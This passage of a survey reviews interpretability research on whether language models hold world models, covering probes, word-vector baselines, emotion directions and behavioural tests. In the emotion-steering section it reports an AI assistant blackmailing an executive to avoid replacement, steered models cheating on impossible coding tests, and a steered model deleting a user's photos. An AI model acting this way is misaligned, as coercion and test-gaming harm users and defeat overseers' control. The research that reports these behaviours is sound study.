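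Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", and presented this as evidence against the view that the models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They explicitly conjectured that the coordinates belong to a model of how the world changes, but did not claim to have found such a model.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark also described how their probes could succeed even if the model had no map. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe can give the French direction a weight of 46, the Norwegian one 62 and the Australian one −25, and so predict a typical latitude for every place. Paris and Marseille would get the same prediction. The probe would have learned each country's latitude from its training labels, since the activations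 would not encode where France is.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give 0.5. For the largest model, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probes usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, since the model might also record larger regions. A probe trained without Norway could still place Norwegian towns near Sweden if the activations marked them as Nordic.

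They also had some evidence from individual neurons. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some whose activity followed location or date although nobody had trained them to. They then held a "time neuron" at several fixed values while the 7-billion-parameter model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". This changed the predicted next digit for a song, a film and a book. They also set single neurons to zero and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. For one "space neuron", all ten concerned climate. For another, five were the word "Europe", after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in".

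These experiments go beyond decoding, but they involve only a few neurons, and a neuron that helps the model write "Europe" may well encode a region rather than a coordinate. The time neuron is better evidence that the model uses the information, because the predicted date changed when the researchers changed the neuron's value.

### The same places without a language model

A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with in a large body of text. An algorithm computes it once, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz used three public sets of 300-number vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors.

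Averaging word vectors does not process the name in context. If a probe on these averages can predict latitude, the information was already available from which words occur together, which is a very clear case of "superficial statistics". A probe on a language model should do at least as well, because the model learns from far more text and can also use word order.

Researchers had known since 2009 that word statistics reflect the rough layout of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark cited this work but objected that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word vectors on their own lists. Barenholtz did, for the world places and the historical figures, using the same kind of probe and the same split into training and test names. The word vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz also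 repeated the Llama-2-7B probes and got 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published values.

Word vectors can contain longitude because the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Closeness to some of these words correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45. The names can also include clues to location, since about a quarter of the world places came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read activations at the word "Iowa", but an average over the whole name still includes that word.

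Llama-2 remains well ahead, and most of its lead comes from the computation in its layers. Averaging the model's own input vectors over each name gives an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60.

### What the extra accuracy consists of

A predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama-2's R² of 0.88 could therefore come entirely from sorting places into countries, with a few mistakes. Predicting death dates from only the century of death gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

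Barenholtz measured what else the probes recover by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what was left. For latitude, the correlation was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B (a smaller language model) and 0.06 for GloVe. For longitude, it was 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. For dates, no correlation within centuries exceeded 0.12. Barenholtz concluded that the language models' advantage comes mostly from choosing the right country or century.

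Part of that advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors, which are also static but each correspond to one Wikipedia article. Each vector is computed from the words around links to its article and from the articles linked with it. The table covers only names that have an entity vector (89% of places and 63% of people), and these names are easier for every method.

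| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
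| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2 at predicting years of death. For places, they match Pythia on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends mostly on the large errors, so it doesn't show how much more precise Pythia's typical prediction is.

Barenholtz then held out entire continents, and every method scored below zero, including Llama-2 (−0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude) and the entity vectors (−0.03 and −0.68). With whole periods of history held out, Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

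The continent result is weaker evidence against a map than it looks, because the test would be hard to pass even if the network had one. A probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes outside the range of nearly all its training examples. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, and a weighted sum cannot easily reproduce that jump. The failure counts against a map in latitude and longitude, but much less against one in some other coordinate system, which is what Gurnee and Tegmark thought the network had.

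The low correlations within countries also depend on how one trains the probe. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. R² fell to almost nothing, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had evidently fitted mainly the differences between countries, which account for most of the variance, and missed finer information in the activations. Also removing what word vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2's activations contain a fair amount of within-country geography that averaged word vectors do not supply, although richer word associations, such as the names of neighbouring towns, might supply it.

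Barenholtz did not run the baseline on the United States list, where Llama-2-7B scored 0.80. That list would be a natural next test because all its places are in one country, although sorting them into states could account for much of the score. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to the American places and the release dates, and looks for curved structures in Llama-2-7B's activations instead of one straight direction per coordinate.

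Barenholtz acknowledges that comparing the entity vectors with a language model is not a fair contest. Each vector already belongs to a specific entity, whereas a language model has to identify the entity from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the lists. They still show that fixed associations can carry most of the decodable information. The largest language model tested, Llama-2-7B, is very small by current standards. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy cannot show that language models have world models, and does not claim that they lack them.

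### Emotion directions

The same baseline applies to claims about internal states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and told it never to name the emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They call the resulting direction in activation space an emotion vector.

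Anthropic did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors assigned 41 to 51% of stories on new topics to the right emotion, compared with 8% by chance. The vector for the emotion word alone got 28 to 33% right. Even when the word "desperate" is forbidden, stories still contain words about the arrests, debts and lost jobs that usually accompany it.

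The baseline cannot account for two parts of the original study. In the first, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and the emotion vectors responded to how dangerous the dose was. In the second, they added emotion vectors to the activations while the model ran, which researchers call steering. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

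Word vectors have no behaviour to steer, so they offer no rival explanation for this result. On programming tasks with impossible tests, steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more often. In one example that Sofroniew and colleagues give, the text shows no sign of desperation, which suggests that steering doesn't change behaviour only by filling the text with desperate language. They say that none of this implies subjective experience.

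### The pain axis and a reply to the baseline

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open-weight models. They took the average activation for sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain, and subtracted the average for control sentences, which included ones about fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They measured how well the direction separated the two groups by AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control (0.5 is chance). On held-out sentences, the AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 for the models and 0.85 to 0.88 for Barenholtz's word vectors.

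The pain direction also seemed distinct from fear when the researchers subtracted controls that included fear sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. Word vectors gave 0.54 to 0.61.

In a revision of October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues replied with their own word-vector tests, and credited Barenholtz with the idea. They agreed that word vectors separate pain sentences from controls. In the language models, conversations in which a user insults or manipulates the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis than conversations in which the user is suffering. In four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Changing pain sentences from "I" to "he" or "she" lowered their average score from 0.84 to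 −0.07 in the language models, but mostly did not lower it in the word vectors.

This is a better answer than a higher AUC would have been, because it identifies something that the models track and the word vectors miss, though it is less clear what that is. The gap persisted when the researchers told the models that they were a nurse, a dog or a talking teapot, and when the user and the assistant swapped lines. The direction may track harm to whoever is about to speak, rather than to the model in particular.

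The steering results are just as ambiguous. Tagliabue and colleagues gave a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model a choice between a button that deletes the user's family photos and one that does nothing. The model never chose deletion without steering, but it did so 75% of the time with the pain direction added, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size. However, the steered model chose a "relief" button with no penalty less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%), whereas an animal in pain usually tries to make it stop. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in both answers on 52% of prompts.

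The direction clearly affects behaviour. The strictest standard of Baker and colleagues also requires that it do so in the way pain should, which is less clear. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that animals in inescapable pain also stop trying to get away. That would fit the results, but they proposed it after seeing them.

### Control tasks and the choice of baseline

The worry that a probe may learn the task itself predates all of these studies. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task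 minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorise much more. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective.

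*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which a probe ranked last on selectivity although it had done well on other tests, and questions the assumption that activations cannot encode a random labelling. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels.

Control tasks would not have caught the problem that Barenholtz found. Each place name appears once, so a probe trained on random coordinates cannot predict the coordinates of a new name, and its control score would be about zero. Llama-2 and GloVe would both pass with high selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". By that standard, averaged word vectors encode latitude. They do in a permissive sense of "encode", but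 Gurnee and Tegmark wanted to show something that word statistics could not explain.

A control can test a specific alternative explanation. To check whether a probe merely detects how far along a chain of reasoning an activation comes from, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all activations at the same position the same random label. A similar control for geography would move each country to a random point on the globe and train a probe on the false map. A probe that only identifies countries should do about as well on the false map as on the real one.

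Li and colleagues make a related demand in their formal definition, which requires that a world model be learned and not follow trivially from the data. In practice, whether a model meets this requirement depends on which baseline a researcher picks. The figures for Llama-2-7B in the table above show this when they are rescaled as the share of the gap between a baseline and a perfect score that the model closes. For coordinates, the model closes 78% of the gap from GloVe but only about half of the gap from entity vectors. For years of death, it closes 61% of the gap from GloVe and less than 10% of the gap from entity vectors. The probe and the test names are the same in each pair of figures.

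Probe scores from two papers cannot be compared unless both ran the same baseline on their own data. The 99% accuracy of the Othello-GPT probes and the 0.88 of the Llama-2 probes are on different scales, and rescaling them does not help much because the baselines leave out different things: flips in Garg's Othello baseline, and context in GloVe. Barenholtz proposes that every decoding study report how well static word vectors perform on the same items, and state whether the network's advantage over them is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure. The word-vector test takes little compute and requires no access to the model.

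## World models judged by behaviour: street maps, orbits and agents

A probe needs access to a network's activations, and its score means little without a baseline. Some researchers avoid both problems by defining a world model by behaviour alone. One definition is that a model has recovered a world if it allows exactly the sequences of moves that the world allows. Another is based on how a model generalises after brief training on a new task. There is also a theorem that an observer can work out how an environment behaves from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent in it. These approaches give conflicting results on similar systems, and their results also conflict with those from probes.

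### Worlds made of states and rules

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call deterministic finite automata. A street grid is one example. Othello is another, because each legal move leads from one position to exactly one other.

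Suppose that a valid sequence of moves *s* leads to the state *q*. The model recovers the world if, for every such *s*, the continuations it can generate after *s* are exactly those that are legal from *q*:

*L*(model, *s*) = *L*(world, *q*)

Here *L* stands for the set of possible continuations of any length. Language models give every continuation a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as possible only if each step has a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

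They prove that a model meets this definition if and only if it gets the set of legal next moves right after every valid sequence. The proof covers only perfect models, so it doesn't justify the usual test, which is to check how often a model's predicted next move is legal. A model that is almost always right about the next move may still encode nothing about the state.

One example is a game called cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into the seven columns of a grid until it is full. Nobody wins by getting four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state consists of the seven column heights. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about these heights. Yet on a grid with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

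Longer continuations can distinguish states that the next move cannot. If column 1 has room for three more discs on one board and five on another, the next three moves cannot distinguish the boards, but four consecutive moves in column 1 are legal only on the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states. It may be hard to find by chance. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues show, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

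They turned this idea into two tests:

- **Compression** uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both, and a pair scores zero if even one sampled continuation passes after one sequence and fails after the other.
- **Distinction** uses two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really are.

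The model that always answers 1/7 does perfectly on compression, since it treats all boards alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from the city's taxi records and generated routes between them. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. A state is the current intersection plus the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

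Three transformers were each trained on a different kind of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. On new pairs of origins and destinations, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks on detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

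| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision / recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

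(The first column is rounded, since no network was perfect. On an untrained network, the probe scored 0.10.)

A linear probe can read the current intersection from the first network's activations 91% of the time, yet that network usually treats two routes to the same state differently. This can happen if the activations store both the current intersection and the last few turns. A probe trained to predict the intersection won't use the turns, but the network's output can depend on both. The network might then allow a left turn after one route to an intersection but not after another.

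Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever it can and adds a false one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The map for the network trained on random walks has some streets that run in directions contradicting their labels and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes are not just occasional random errors added to a correct map.

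The network's low distinction recall may reflect its training routes as much as its knowledge of the streets. The definition requires a model to allow every legal continuation, so a taxi driver with a perfect map who only ever took the quickest route would not meet it. Training on shortest paths similarly encourages a network to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1%. The detour test is fairer in this respect because the network only has to reach the destination by legal turns. It did so 8% of the time when one turn in ten was replaced.

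The compression score also penalizes small errors heavily. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and gave the pair a zero if there was a single mismatch. If each continuation had 50 turns and mismatches occurred independently at about one turn in 2,200, half of all pairs would score zero. This may be why the network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 on compression but still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were random. When continuations were one turn long, its compression score was 1.00.

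### Othello by the same tests

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two published versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the network's own, the random-game version still produced valid games 97% of the time, and the championship version only 5%. According to Vafa and colleagues, the two versions had scored about equally on the usual tests (legal next moves and probes).

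The championship network may have failed the compression test partly because it was trained to predict strong players' moves, and the order of earlier moves may reveal something about who is playing. Two games that reach the same board could then have different likely next moves, and the test would count a good prediction as an error. This does not explain why so few of the network's games stayed legal after detours, since making legal moves requires only knowing the board.

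The same paper tested language models of the time on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often judged a further clue differently depending on which set it had been given. These models are long out of date, but the example still shows that the tests can be run without access to activations or even token probabilities.

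### Adapting a model to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the group, looks for world models in how a network learns. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to other purposes. The group points out that tests on a single task, including their own from 2024, do not reflect how people use these models, and proposes the inductive bias probe instead. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the data. Despite its name, the probe does not read activations.

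For Othello, the procedure starts by assigning every board a label of 0 or 1 at random. The researchers fine-tune the network (that is, train it a little further) on a small number of games with these labels and record its predictions for other games. Then they repeat this with new random labels. If the network generalises by board position, two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction each time, and games that reach different boards should not consistently agree. Two scores measure this:

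R-IB = *P*(predictions agree | same state)

D-IB = 1 − *P*(predictions agree | different states)

Vafa and colleagues report both scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They depend only on whether two inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher describes Othello discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", a choice that had decided whether linear probes worked on Othello-GPT.

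A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. The same architecture without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play legally had not made the network generalise by board position. It seems to have generalised partly by which moves were legal. Different boards often allow the same next moves, and the trained networks treated such boards as more alike than boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of these networks to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

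D-IB may be too strict for a game like Othello. When labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than any other two. A learner that represents the 64 squares separately will still tend to give such boards the same label, and D-IB penalises this. The low R-IB is harder to justify, because a learner that relied on the board alone would give the same output for any two games that reach the same board.

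### Newton's laws and planetary orbits

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper is about planetary orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

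Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. They found that it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

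They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself. Newton's law gives its size as

*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. On planets from our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, the predictions were poor. For a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·*m*₁)), with no mention of distance. A comparison model that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

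That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which had to infer the masses from positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the sequences contain little information about that mass, even though it appears in the formula. The missing information could explain some of the error across solar systems, but not why distance is missing from the law.

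In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens carry no information about which bins are close together, so the network has to learn this. In the published network, Liu and colleagues could predict a bin's coordinate from its learned vector with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space cannot easily compute a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance.

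Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What linear probes could recover depended on how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse (R² of about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse). Liu and colleagues call the networks with 100 positions Keplerian and those with two Newtonian. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions.

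This reply uses a different standard from the experiment it answers. Liu and colleagues showed that the force was decodable, but did not test whether their networks would use it to generalise to new tasks. Their problem was also easier, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every simulated system, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. Their work does establish that the original failure was not inevitable for transformers. It also shows that the verdict depends on the chosen theory, because a network that fails a test for the state used in Newton's theory may model the state used in Kepler's very accurately.

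### A theorem about capable agents

Whereas Vafa and colleagues study networks that predict sequences, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that act to achieve goals. They ask whether Rodney Brooks was right that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world. They define a world model as a transition model, meaning any approximation of the transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) with a limited error.

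The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

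The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then compute an estimate *P̂* of any transition probability *P* from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 4%, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.10 at a depth of 50 and about 0.01 at a depth of 5,000. Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at a depth of 50 is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability, so the estimate might not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

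The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Imagine a robot whose push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. An observer asks it to push the door 20 separate times and to aim for either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. The robot's first action reveals which aim it has chosen. When *r* is 5, "more than 5" is the better choice, with a 58% chance of success. When *r* is 6, "at most 6" is better, with a 61% chance. The observer raises *r* one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 6, and concludes that the door opens on roughly 6 pushes in 20. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

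The argument fails for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to open a door without knowing how likely it is to work. If kicking the door works 10% of the time, pushing is the right choice whether it works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound on the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for these immediate goals.

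They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Their algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited for the claim that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as a "model" under that theorem. Their own theorem is more demanding because it requires accurate predictions. It still proves only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, and they say explicitly that it does not show the agent uses a model to plan.

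### Weaker assumptions and stranger cases

No real agent has a guaranteed success rate on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is less than optimal and acts only on the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This does not refute the theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof needs only a small set of goals.

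Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose chances of success depend on that transition alone. In web tasks, for example, success may hinge on logging in, and it doesn't matter if the agent has a false picture of pages it never visits. For failure rates below one half, their error bound is

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

With the same numbers as before (a probability of 0.5, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 4%), it comes to about 0.02 instead of 0.10. However, their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's implied model against a known environment but cannot discover how an unknown environment works.

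Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Such an agent must therefore still encode its environment, although the estimates are worse. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random, with each goal requiring a choice between only two sequences.

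The extension to hidden states leads to a result that Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". Even if every state looks the same to the agent, an observer can still recover the transition probabilities from its choices. In the door example, suppose a robot cannot tell where it is or whether the door has opened, and so cannot tell whether it has achieved its goal. It can still move at random until it has happened to push the door 20 times, because the theorem has no penalty for delay. Its only informed decision is the first one, between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*", which requires knowing the odds.

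This robot hardly seems to have a world model in the everyday sense, since it could not use its knowledge to find the door. Cifuentes suggests that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in such an environment would not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

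### Conflicting verdicts

| System | Is the state decodable? | Sequence tests (2024) | Generalisation (2025) | General-agents theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello transformer, random games | yes | passes | poor, in a separately trained network | does not apply, no goals |
| Othello transformer, championship games | yes | fails | no result | does not apply, no goals |
| Manhattan transformer, shortest paths | mostly | fails | no result | does not apply, goals too simple |
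| blind robot that knows the odds | no result | no result | no result | has a world model |

The Manhattan result does not appear to contradict the theorem, which requires an agent that can handle sequences of goals and choices between them as well as single goals. The network trained on shortest paths reliably reaches its destinations without a coherent map, but each of its routes has only one destination, and the detour test suggests that the network would not meet the theorem's requirement.

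The two findings on Othello are also compatible. The 2024 test measured whether a trained network allows the right continuations. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on a few examples, which changed its weights, and examined what it learned. A network can track the full board to predict moves even if fine-tuning mostly picks up a more prominent feature, such as which moves are legal. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore depends on both the network and the fine-tuning method, and doesn't show that the board is missing from the activations.

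### The lookup-table objection

Li and colleagues defined a world model in deliberate contrast to the 2024 definition. They do not count their tic-tac-toe lookup table as a model of the game, but it would satisfy the 2024 definition if it allowed exactly the legal continuations. The general-agents theorem has the same weakness because it treats a policy as a mapping from histories and goals to actions, so a huge table of good choices would "contain" a world model just as a planner would.

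Li and colleagues give another reason to look inside the network. They argue that people usually want to know whether good performance will continue outside the test conditions. A table and a set of rules may behave identically on every tested input but differ on the next one.

The usual reply is that no such table could exist for any sizeable world. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) makes this argument in discussing what an agent needs, citing Richens and colleagues. A table for deciding between walking and taking the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals. Any workable system has to encode general relationships instead, such as the fact that rain makes walking less attractive. In Manhattan, with about two streets leaving each intersection, there are roughly 10³⁰ routes of 100 turns from a single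 starting point, far too many for any network to store.

This reply rules out complete tables, but a system can be much more compact than a table and still not be a world model. Melanie Mitchell thought this was true of Othello-GPT, whose many local rules are much more compact than a list of games. The inductive bias probe deals with the objection better. A table indexed by move sequences would fail it because the table provides no basis for treating two sequences alike on a new task.

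Defenders of behavioural tests can also point out that decodable states do not guarantee coherent behaviour. The probe can usually decode the current intersection from the shortest-path network's activations, but it doesn't show that one random turn in ten is enough to ruin more than 90% of the network's routes. The detour test reveals this failure but doesn't explain it. In the Manhattan experiment, the shortest-path network's compression score was lower at intersections with more two-way streets. To find out why, researchers would have to compare the activations produced by different routes to the same intersection.

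## Whether different models share one representation

Probes and behavioural tests compare a network with a board, a map or an orbit, while another line of research compares networks with each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same reality.

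### Comparing two tables of similarities

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the twelfth neuron in one has no counterpart in the other. Instead, they run the same inputs through both networks and work out how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. Huh and colleagues measure this by multiplying the two inputs' activations together, neuron by neuron, and adding up the products:

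*K*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = ⟨*f*(*xᵢ*), *f*(*xⱼ*)⟩

Each network has a table of similarities, and alignment is how closely two networks' tables match. Comparing an image model with a language model involves treating a picture and its caption as the same input.

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) illustrates the idea with a dog, a cat, a wolf and a jellyfish. Suppose three models produce these similarities, where 1 means identical:

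| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| dog, wolf | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| cat, wolf | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dog, jellyfish | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| cat, jellyfish | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| wolf, jellyfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Models A and C group the three mammals and set the jellyfish apart. Model B sets the wolf apart, as an image model might if it had learned to separate indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

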